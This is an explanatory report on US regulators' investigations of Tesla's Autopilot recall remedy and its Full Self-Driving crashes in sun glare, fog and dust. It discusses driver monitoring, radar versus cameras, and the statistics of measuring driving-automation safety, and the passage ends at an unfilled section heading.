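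More monitoring just after activation addresses what happened at Delray Beach, where Jeremy Banner seems to have let go of the wheel about two seconds after turning on Autosteer. A warning within the next few seconds might have made him look up. But Tesla later changed the check's sensitivity and the period over which it sampled the driver's behavior, and NHTSA did not publish whether this made the check stricter or more lenient. Unlike a replaced brake hose, a software remedy can be altered remotely by the manufacturer after recall statistics count the car as fixed.

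The one-week suspension strengthened the strikeout rule, which had locked a driver out only until the end of the trip. A strikeout is a forced shutdown of Autopilot after three strikes. A driver can now get a strike for receiving frequent warnings as well as for letting one escalate, though other conditions may apply. This change could penalize drivers like the drunk driver in Montgomery County, who obeyed 150 messages and apparently never got a strike. McGee's 23 strikeouts in three months would have exceeded either threshold for a suspension, if the new software counted them the same way.

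Suspending Autosteer can't deter a driver whom the car never warns. In the emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, only two of eleven drivers had received an attention alert in the five minutes before the crash. The remedy would have helped the other nine only if it made the car detect their inattention.

### How many cars got the update

Tesla first sent the update to cars with a cabin camera and one of its two newest Autopilot computers. Cars with older hardware or no cabin camera would get a remedy later, according to Tesla's owner page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. Owners could install the update when it suited them, without a service appointment.

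By the end of March 2024, 1,821,966 cars, or 90 percent of those recalled, had received the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025, with 23,728 cars outstanding. Tesla listed no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe of two million cars, some more than ten years old, so some of the outstanding cars have probably left the road.

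Over-the-air updates have an advantage here, because recalls that require a trip to a workshop often leave a much larger share of cars unrepaired. But the figure counts the cars that received the software, not the owners who turned on the one-pull option.

### Twenty crashes in updated cars

On April 25, 2024, the day NHTSA closed its engineering analysis, it opened recall query RQ24-009 to check whether the remedy was adequate. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists several reasons: crashes in updated cars, NHTSA's preliminary tests, the fact that part of the remedy was optional, and updates Tesla had released outside the recall.

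NHTSA knew of 20 relevant crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and it listed no injuries or deaths in them. The table compares these crashes with those NHTSA kept from the second batch of its earlier review.

| Type of crash | August 2022 to August 2023, before the recall | Updated cars, December 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 68 | 9 |
| Loss of traction | 92 | 6 |
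| Unnoticed override of Autosteer | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 216 | 20 |
| Average per month | About 18 | About 4.5 |

The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types. The two counts do not establish that crashes fell by three quarters, because the second covers only cars with the update, which many cars did not have in the first weeks. The second count was also preliminary, and NHTSA may not yet have received or reviewed every report. Neither count includes the miles driven.

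The five override crashes are the most informative. TACC stayed on in all of them, which shouldn't be possible with the one-pull option on. Unless the option malfunctioned, all five drivers must have been using the old two-pull setting. Their cars counted as remedied, but with that setting, the part of the remedy meant for this problem was off.

None of the five changes in the recall dealt directly with wet roads. Tesla released a separate update to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, when tires lose contact with a wet road. Another update addressed high-speed collisions in captive turn lanes, where a through lane becomes turn-only. NHTSA said it had pointed out both conditions to Tesla before the recall. As with the 2021 emergency-light update, these updates may have improved the cars, but because they were not part of a recall, Tesla did not have to report how many cars received them.

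NHTSA also tested updated cars at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. This suggests that any general tightening of the monitoring depended on the camera. If so, older cars without a camera may have kept much the same warning schedule as before, and drivers of other cars could restore the old schedule by covering the camera.

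NHTSA gave no test results for an uncovered camera and did not describe the speeds or roads. It may not have tested the moments just after activation or the approach to a stop sign, when the update was supposed to be stricter. The test measured only when warnings began, not the effects of the larger text or the suspensions.

### NHTSA's seventeen questions

In its letter of May 6, NHTSA asked Tesla 17 questions, with answers due by July 1. Insurance Journal reported that the agency wanted data comparing cars before and after the update, including how many hands-on-wheel warnings they issued. For each car, NHTSA asked when Tesla had sent the update, when the owner had installed it, and how many strikes, strikeouts and suspensions the car had recorded.

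For each of the five changes, NHTSA asked Tesla for the engineering reasons, any tests on human participants, and any prediction of the percentage of crashes the change would prevent. It asked why the one-pull option was not the default and how many cars had it switched on each week. It also asked what role the cabin camera played before and after the recall.

In one question, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every job in Autopilot's development that involved human factors, the study of how people use machines. It also asked how many people held each job and why Tesla had eliminated any of the positions. The agency evidently suspected that Tesla had designed a remedy for driver inattention without enough expertise in human attention, though it had not shown this and the question did not assume it.

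NHTSA asked Tesla how many crashes it had expected each update outside the recall to prevent, and how many each had prevented. It also asked whether Tesla would file a recall for those updates and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. If Tesla didn't answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations.

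Tesla sent its first response on July 1. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) states that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it, so no public version is available. In August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until August 28 to answer the human factors question. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) then extended the deadline for attachments about the other updates to September 4 because of technical trouble with the agency's new portal.

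That memo, dated August 27, 2024, is the latest known NHTSA document on the query. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening RQ24-009, NHTSA had not announced a decision to close or upgrade it, or a finding on whether the remedy was adequate. The query therefore appears to be still open, though the public file does not show whether anyone is actively working on it.

Such delays are not unusual. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Unexpected braking can be a false positive, so NHTSA was examining complaints that Teslas braked too readily while also examining crashes in which they braked too little or not at all.

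### Whether to fix the car or the driver's supervision

Critics objected to the recall because it did not improve how the car recognizes a trailer or a stopped vehicle, or change the limits on where Autosteer could be used. Tesla told owners that neither the recall nor the remedy "disables Autosteer or features that rely on Autosteer", so they could still use it on roads with crossing traffic. AgriNews (2023) noted that cars without a cabin camera still relied on the steering-wheel check, which some drivers had found easy to fool.

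Tesla held that the driver operates the car. On its page for owners, it answered "Yes" to whether a recalled car was safe to drive, then warned that misuse could increase the risk of a collision. According to The Washington Times (2024), the company has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving and needs a fully attentive driver.

Tesla has the stronger argument on detection, at least for this recall. No Level 2 car recognizes every obstacle, so drivers would have to keep watching even after a large improvement. By NHTSA's account, a more reliable car could also make drivers less watchful, which is a reason to fix the monitoring first. But the driver's duty to supervise doesn't justify weak monitoring, because according to the recall, the controls might not have been enough to make drivers supervise. That duty also doesn't explain why Tesla left the most direct fix for mode confusion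 switched off.

The critics have a stronger case about road limits. The software has to detect when the car is off the highway to apply stricter checks there, and Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autosteer from turning on. It chose to let drivers decide, as it had since the NTSB first asked for restrictions in 2017, which left the risk of crashes into crossing trailers in place.

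### Data that would show whether the remedy worked

A useful comparison would start with crashes per million miles on Autopilot, calculated separately for cars with and without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage split this way, by week and by hardware version. Because the update was released in stages, analysts could make the test fairer by taking the change in crash rate among the cars that got it first and subtracting the change over the same weeks among those still waiting. This would remove effects that all the cars shared, such as winter weather, but not every difference between the groups, because the first group had newer hardware and owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

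The data would have to cover a long enough period. If the remedy prevents a quarter of the crashes and there would otherwise be 18 a month, as in the year before the recall, the expected totals over four and a half months are 81 without the remedy and 61 with it. The random variation in the difference between the two totals is about the square root of their sum, here 12, so a gap of 20 could easily be chance. Over a year, the totals are 216 and 162, and the gap of 54 is almost three times the random variation of 19. Even with the mileage, NHTSA's first 20 crashes were too few to show whether the remedy worked.

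Fatal crashes are too rare for this method. NHTSA found four in the three main groups in the year before August 2023. If the remedy prevented one of those four each year, the gap would take nearly 30 years of data to reach twice the random variation.

Crash rates for Autopilot alone could also mislead. A driver suspended from Autosteer might crash while steering without it. Others might switch to FSD, and their crashes would no longer count as Autopilot crashes. An analysis should therefore include all the miles the same cars drive, with any system or none. NHTSA asked for mileage without Autopilot and for the dates on which each car had FSD, which would help with both problems.

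A count of hands-on-wheel warnings is hard to interpret. It could rise because the car now issues warnings more readily or because drivers are paying less attention, and it could fall because drivers are watching the road more or because they have learned to touch the wheel just before the message appears. Cabin-camera measurements of how long drivers look away would be better evidence, particularly if they came from the same drivers before and after the update.

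Some parts of the remedy would be easier to evaluate separately. For the one-pull option, analysts could compare how often cars leave the road after an override with the option on and with it off, counting all such crashes, not just those in which TACC stayed on. For the checks near traffic controls, they could compare crashes at stop signs and lights with crashes elsewhere on the same roads. If crashes fell only at the signs and lights, the checks would be a likely reason.

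All of these comparisons depend on complete and timely crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after the agency found many reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, so any remedy that NHTSA evaluated soon after its release would look more effective than it was.

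## Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and dust

The 2023 recall concerned Autosteer, and NHTSA set aside 75 FSD Beta crashes in the review that led to it. The agency investigates FSD in separate cases, one of which includes a death on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

### The crash on Interstate 17

A 2021 Model Y running on FSD hit and killed Johna Story, 71. According to Carscoops, she had pulled over to help people involved in an earlier crash. The Arizona police put the time at just after 5 p.m. on November 27, KQED reported, while NHTSA dates the crash to November 28. Both dates are probably right, because Tesla seems to report crash times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona. In that time zone, the crash would have happened just after midnight on November 28.

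The sun sets there at about 5:15 p.m. in late November, so it was about two degrees above the horizon. On a level road, people and vehicles a few hundred feet ahead also appear within about a degree of the horizon. Video from the Tesla, which Bloomberg obtained and Carscoops described, shows direct sunlight obscuring the road, although there were warning signs before the impact. Axios (2025) wrote that the footage illustrates the risk of sun or dust blinding FSD.

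Tesla had also blamed a bright sky for the Williston crash, but the sun was behind the car. The evidence for glare is much better in the Arizona crash. According to an Associated Press report quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, police said the collision happened because the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes, and they did not charge the driver. That page, on a bicycle law website, calls glare "more an excuse than anything else" because a driver who cannot see, human or computer, has to slow down.

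Sun glare exposes a weakness in Level 2 driving that the earlier crashes did not. At Williston and Culver City, a driver who looked up would have seen the truck. Low sun can dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time, so the driver is least reliable as a backup just when the cameras are impaired. A person still has some advantages, such as a sun visor and the ability to guess from other drivers' behavior that something is wrong ahead.

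Tesla settled a lawsuit over Story's death, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The company said it had changed cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators.

### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, on October 17, 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes that occurred after a Tesla on FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall.

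| | PE24-031, October 2024 | EA26-002, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more to examine |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | FSD's controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

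The change in the alleged defect matters more than the larger numbers. In 2024, NHTSA was investigating whether FSD could drive safely in poor visibility, but by 2026 it was focusing on whether the software could recognize poor visibility and warn the driver in time. If the case ends in a recall limited to that narrower defect, Tesla could comply by improving the warnings without changing the cameras, much as the Autosteer recall didn't change detection.

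Nine crashes are very few for 3.2 million cars, but the true number is probably higher. NHTSA's notice for the new stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that gaps in Tesla's data and labeling had kept the company from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The problem may be especially bad for crashes in poor visibility. If the software doesn't recognize glare, for example, the car's log may not show that glare was involved, and someone would have to watch the video to find out.

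### How glare, fog and dust degrade an image

A digital camera measures how much light reaches each pixel during an exposure. Each pixel has a maximum, and anything brighter comes out white. When the sun is in the frame, a short exposure keeps the sky from turning white but leaves a car or person in front of it dark and noisy. A longer exposure brightens the car, but the white area around the sun grows and may cover it. Combining several exposures reduces the problem but does not remove it.

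Sunlight also reduces contrast in parts of the image well away from the sun, because dirt on the glass and reflections inside the lens scatter some of the light across the whole frame. Suppose, for illustration, that the road has a brightness of 100 and a car on it has a brightness of 50. If scattered sunlight adds 900 everywhere, the road becomes 1,000 and the car 950. The car goes from being 50 percent darker than the road to only 5 percent darker.

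Fog and dust scatter light on its way from the object to the camera, so their effect grows with distance:

contrast at distance *d* = original contrast × e^(−3*d*/*V*)

Here *V* is the visibility, the distance at which an object keeps about 5 percent of its contrast. When the visibility is 200 feet, a stopped car keeps 47 percent of its contrast at 50 feet and 22 percent at 100 feet.

An attentive driver needs about 345 feet to stop from 65 mph. A driver who first notices a stopped car at 200 feet will still hit it at about 55 mph. To stop within 200 feet, the driver can be going no faster than about 45 mph. In thick fog or dust, a car that relies on cameras therefore has to slow down before any hazard appears, however good its software is at recognizing vehicles.

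NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers can deal with general rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and a camera can compensate for some bright light by changing its exposure. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds another possible cause, condensation inside the camera housing, which can blur the image while the driver has a clear view through the windshield.

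### Missing the hazard and missing the glare

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it also developed a degradation detection system, software meant to notice when the camera images are poor and warn the driver. Tesla has not published how it works. NHTSA's July letter gives some idea of the sequence, because the agency asked how long each stage takes:

1. Something that obscures the view, such as a dust cloud, comes into sight, and the system recognizes it.
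2. The system decides whether to keep driving or hand over to the driver.
3. The car alerts the driver.
4. If the system is handing over, it disengages, perhaps after slowing the car.

All of this has to happen early enough for the driver to act. A car traveling at 65 mph needs 345 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. If the software takes two seconds to recognize the glare and another second to issue an alert, the car has to be at least 6.6 seconds, or about 630 feet, from a stationary hazard when the glare begins. A driver who is dazzled or looking at a phone needs longer.

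As with automatic emergency braking, the system's threshold involves a trade-off between false warnings and missed problems. Drivers face low sun on many clear mornings and evenings, so a low threshold would produce many warnings. NHTSA asked Tesla for the false positives and false negatives of two versions of this software, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the software miss more real problems. Tesla had a reason to make such changes, since NHTSA was investigating unexpected braking until July 2026.

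In glare, FSD can miss a hazard and, separately, can fail to detect that the images are too poor to rely on. The outcome depends on whether one or both failures occur.

| | Software recognizes that the image is poor | Software treats the image as good |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the hazard | The car brakes, and the driver gets a warning too | The car brakes |
| Software misses the hazard | A warning or a lower speed gives the driver a chance | The car keeps its speed and gives no warning |

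A system that fails in only one of these ways may still avoid a crash. But the two failures are unlikely to be independent, because the degradation detection system relies on the same images that FSD uses to detect vehicles. A washed-out image of a truck can resemble one of an empty road in bright light. In the worst case, the two failures always coincide, and degradation detection prevents no crashes.

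Recognizing poor images matters even more in a car without a driver, because the car has nobody to warn and must slow down or stop by itself. In May 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis in Austin would cope with glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025).

### Late warnings and lost vehicles

NHTSA's findings of March 2026 suggest that both failures occurred in the same crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In its answers, Tesla disclosed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD recognized no problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

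Electrek applied the finding that the system lost track of vehicles to the crashes in general, but NHTSA reported it only for the additional crashes. The agency has not published how many additional crashes there were, how much warning each driver got, whether the vehicles ahead were moving, or how long an attentive driver would have had to react. It did publish that last figure for 109 of the Autopilot crashes. A person might have seen no better than the cameras in some of these crashes, so it is too early to conclude that the drivers could have prevented them.

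Tesla reported the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update. The seven-month delay doesn't by itself prove that Tesla broke the reporting rules, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash.

Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, for example by reducing the speed of impact from 60 mph to 50. By the same analysis, the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six, either because the software would still not have recognized the poor visibility or because recognizing it would not have helped. In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla began work on the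 update, NHTSA still did not know when the company had released it or which cars had it.

### The removal of radar

Tesla dropped radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in May 2021. The Arizona car was a 2021 Model Y, so it could have been built with or without radar. Radar would probably have made no difference, because NHTSA describes FSD as relying only on cameras.

Radio waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight does not blind radar, so critics regard Tesla's removal of radar as the root of the problem. Tesla engineers reportedly warned the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Other developers of automated driving usually combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser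 light, as Automotive Dive noted.

Musk has given two main reasons for using cameras alone. The first is that when the radar detects an object and the camera does not, the software has to choose which to use, and he considers that ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one sensor. This version of his argument appears in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated on a Chinese finance site. His second reason is that cameras had improved so much that radar now added more noise than information. In private messages that Electrek's editor published, Musk wrote that the probability of safety would be higher with "pure vision" than with vision and radar.

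In the same messages, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed. Electrek, however, reports that these radars are now widespread. They can measure height and direction much more precisely than the units in older Teslas, so they can better distinguish a stopped car from a bridge. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then gave it up.

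A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose the software is estimating how far to the left or right a vehicle ahead is, which radar measures poorly. In this invented example, the camera is typically wrong by 1 foot in clear weather and 15 feet in glare, the radar is typically wrong by 6 feet in both, and their errors are independent. The best way to combine the two is to weight each measurement by 1/(its typical error)².

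| Method | Typical error, clear weather | Typical error, glare |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 ft | 15.0 ft |
| Plain average of camera and radar | 3.0 ft | 8.1 ft |
| Weights that suit clear weather, used all the time | 1.0 ft | 14.6 ft |
| Weights that change with the conditions | 1.0 ft | 5.6 ft |

In clear weather, adding radar to the camera barely reduces the error, and crudely averaging the two sensors' estimates triples it. This supports Musk's point about noise, since most driving is in clear weather. In glare, radar cuts the error by more than half, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable and shifts weight to the radar. With the clear-weather weights, radar hardly helps, so a car with radar would still need to detect when its camera is degraded.

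Radar could make that detection easier, though. If the radar detects a vehicle 200 feet ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement is evidence that one of them has failed. The software can then slow the car a little and alert the driver without deciding which sensor is right. This avoids the danger Musk sees in such conflicts, which is that the software may choose wrongly. It does limited harm if the radar was wrong, but it causes more false alarms.

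Radar would have helped more in some of these crashes than in others. It tracks moving vehicles very well, so it might well have kept FSD from losing track of one ahead in fog. It is much weaker on stationary objects, which software tends to discount, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car, so an older radar might not have saved Johna Story. The cars that crashed in Williston, Delray Beach and Culver City all had radar and still hit trucks in good visibility or ordinary darkness.

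### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, NHTSA asked for every email, meeting note, test record and safety assessment connected with the document. The agency wrote that it appeared "particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on vision alone.

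The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss, and argues that this could turn a design choice into a defect that Tesla knew about. That reading of the title is plausible and fits NHTSA's description. But the title could be ironic, and the document could also be a proposal that others at Tesla rejected for good reasons, or a study of a few cases in which radar had helped. Even if it found that radar would have prevented some crashes, cameras alone could still be safer overall, since radar also causes some false braking.

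The document would be more damaging if it showed that Tesla knew its degradation detection system missed glare or dust and released it without telling drivers. Such a flaw is closer to the defect NHTSA alleges, and a company can know its cars have it regardless of what it believes about radar.

Tesla has kept its answers in the case confidential. It told NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publication would help competitors improve their technology, and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear Tesla's brand. Another set of answers, from summer 2025, has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

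### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla switched the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of whether drivers would still notice the alert and respond.

A driver who is looking at a phone can hear a chime but will miss a silent message on a screen, whatever its color. Removing the sound therefore weakened the alert most for distracted drivers, who needed it most. Tesla may reasonably have wanted to keep its loud warnings meaningful, since drivers would have learned to ignore a chime that sounded often in mild glare. It could also have kept the chime for severe cases. Tesla's reason for the change is not public. Neither is the date, so it is unclear whether any of the nine cars had the silent alert.

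### Counting photons

Tesla has also tried to address glare by getting more out of its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the report that closed the preliminary evaluation, cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla announced a breakthrough, saying that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Cameras normally compress those readings to make an image for people. In a simplified example, a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture has 256, so each group of 16 raw levels becomes one. A road that reads 3,020 and a car that reads 3,008 look the same in the picture. The raw readings still differ, and software trained on them might detect the car.

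The method could therefore recover faint contrast from a washed-out image, but it can't recover anything from a pixel already at its maximum value or show an object when dust has scattered nearly all the light from it. "Eliminates" is probably too strong even for glare, and Tesla's claim did not cover fog or dust.

NHTSA asked which cars and software versions have the method, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Engineers should be able to test the last point for at least some crashes if Tesla kept the raw sensor data. If it kept only compressed video, they would have to estimate the raw readings.

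### "All conditions"

NHTSA's letter lists 15 examples of what Tesla and Musk have said or shown in public. For each, the agency asked whether it was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has. On X, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post whose video stated that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Another example is a video of a driver making espresso with FSD on and the seat too far back to reach the steering wheel.

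Some of these claims may be literally true. FSD may well keep running in a whiteout, but that worries NHTSA because a system that stays on when its cameras can't make out the road gives the driver the impression that they can see it. Tesla can point out that it states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision, and that several of the posts use the word "Supervised". But the posts about weather contradict the idea that the driver should expect less of the car in fog.

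It is hard to show that the posts contributed to any crash. All the X posts on the list are from October 2024 or later, so none can have influenced the driver in Arizona. They are more relevant to whether drivers today understand the system's limits. When NHTSA sent its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it suspected that drivers might not realize they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A driver can choose not to turn FSD on in fog, but a driver already using it on a clear highway can't control whether the road will curve into the setting sun or a dust cloud will blow across it.

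NHTSA had already raised a related concern in 2025, about a feature that appeared to suggest FSD to drowsy drivers. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, wrote in an email to Tesla that this could encourage overreliance and recommend FSD to people unable to supervise it. Topka (2025) also cited recent statements from Tesla and its representatives that updates would reduce the need for driver attention and bring fewer "nags". Fewer nags make sense if FSD rarely needs help, but they also make the degradation warning more important, because it may be the only sign that the car needs the driver's help.

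### Tesla's deadlines and the state of the case

NHTSA's letter contained 24 requests, with answers due by August 12, 2026. On August 5 Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The new deadline was September 23.

| Due August 12 | Due September 23 |
|---|---|
| Mileage by driving mode | Details of each crash |
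| What the cameras can detect in fog, smoke and glare | "Radar Saves Us" and related records |
| How the degradation detection system works, and its error counts | The direct photon-count method |
| The change from a red to a yellow alert | Tests and software changes related to the alleged defect |
| The 15 public statements | Changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility |

Tesla did not have to give NHTSA a full answer in August and could postpone some parts, including the material on radar. Tesla said that finding and compiling the documents would take six more weeks. No public record shows whether the company met either deadline.

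By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall, a defect finding or a decision to close EA26-002, and the case appears to be open. NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of FSD, which Tesla released in November, adjusts how the car controls its speed in bad weather. If that means the car slows down when the images are poor, it deals with fog more directly than a warning does, because a warning depends on the driver seeing better than the cameras.

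## Why ordinary highway driving did not reveal these failures

By June 2016, when Tesla announced the Williston crash, its customers had driven about 130 million miles on Autopilot. Almost all of that driving had gone well, but the car at Williston did not react to a trailer crossing its path. Official braking tests had not included such situations. They occur so rarely in ordinary highway driving that even a very high mileage is weak evidence of how a car will handle them.

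### Braking tests behind another car

NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Euro NCAP have tested collision warnings and automatic emergency braking (AEB) for about a decade, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes involving Fords. All three use the same basic situations, in which the test car approaches a stopped, slow-moving or braking vehicle from behind in the same lane. The table compares the top speeds of the stopped-vehicle tests for 2022 cars with the speeds of two Tesla crashes.

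| Test or crash | Speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, AEB | Up to 25 mph |
| IIHS, AEB | Up to 25 mph |
| NHTSA, forward collision warning | Up to 45 mph |
| Euro NCAP, warning and AEB | Up to 50 mph |
| Delray Beach crash | 69 mph |
| Williston crash | 74 mph |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.7 g, a car stops from 25 mph in about 30 feet and from 70 mph in about 235 feet. Software that detects a stopped car only 40 feet ahead can therefore pass a 25 mph test. At 70 mph, a car with the same software would hit the stopped car at about 64 mph.

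In 2016 NHTSA's ratings tested even less. The agency had rated warning systems since the 2010 model year but was not due to add automatic emergency braking until 2018, according to NHTSA (2017), the report that closed its first Autopilot investigation. The agency had no test for crossing vehicles, which earlier research prototypes had failed to detect reliably.

The tests were still useful, because rear-end crashes are common and AEB prevents many of them. Engineers also knew about the situations the tests left out. NHTSA described crossing vehicles and cut-outs, like the later one at Culver City, as beyond the technology of the time. It cited Volvo's 2016 manual, which warned about cut-outs, and BMW's statement that its cruise control does not slow for cross traffic. Neither the tests nor the manuals showed how often drivers would fail to brake when the car didn't.

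### What is known of Tesla's own testing

Tesla has published little about how it tested Autopilot before release. NHTSA reported that the company had tested and validated safeguards against driver misuse before releasing the system widely, but did not describe the tests or say how many people took part or what counted as a pass.

It also noted that Tesla had designed AEB to detect stationary objects in the car's path when Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) was on. NHTSA's track tests used dummy cars, so they did not show whether this function worked for a barrier or the side of a trailer.

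In 2021 NHTSA asked how much road testing and simulation Tesla required before it released new software, and Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator approved FSD but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, Popa reported. Tesla may have tested parked fire trucks and crossing trailers extensively. Without the records, outsiders can't tell whether it missed these failures, or found them and decided the driver would be an adequate backup.

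Road testing with an attentive driver can also miss these failures. A good test driver who sees a fire truck in the lane will brake before it is clear whether the software would have. Engineers can check by replaying the sensor data through the software, but they first have to know which few seconds to replay.

### One death in 130 million miles

One death in 130 million miles is a rate of 0.77 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organization RAND, gives the US average for 2013 as 1.09. Autopilot's rate therefore looked about 30 percent lower.

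A single death is too few to establish this. If a fleet can expect *m* deaths over some distance, the probability of no deaths is about e^(−*m*), and the probability of exactly one is about *m* × e^(−*m*). A 95 percent interval leaves out the values of *m* that would make the observed count very unlikely:

- If *m* were 5.57, the chance of seeing one death or none would be only 2.5 percent. Over 130 million miles, that is 4.3 deaths per 100 million.
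- If *m* were 0.025, the chance of seeing even one death would be only 2.5 percent. That is 0.02 deaths per 100 million miles.

Autopilot's true death rate could plausibly have been from about a fiftieth of the US average to four times it. One more death would have doubled Autopilot's recorded rate to 1.5 per 100 million miles, well above the average.

The comparison also favored Autopilot because the national figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, as well as old cars and every type of road. Autopilot's miles came from new, expensive cars, mostly on highways.

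In the same announcement, Tesla said its data showed that Autopilot used with driver oversight gave a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving. The death count could not support that claim, but Tesla may have relied on other data, such as airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet of fully self-driving cars would need to demonstrate its safety. If the death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting *r* to the US average and that chance to 5 percent gives:

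*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would require a longer test. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need to drive about 435 million miles, more than three times what Tesla had, and other goals would require far more driving.

| Goal | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
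|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than average, if none occur | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| Have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rate 20 percent better than average | 11 billion | 65 million |

Carmakers can now collect data over these distances from customers' cars, which small test fleets could never provide, but the evidence arrives only after the cars are on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that accurate measurement might be impossible until a great many such cars are on the road. For a Level 2 system, the resulting rate measures the software and the driver together.

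### How a low average hides a rare scene

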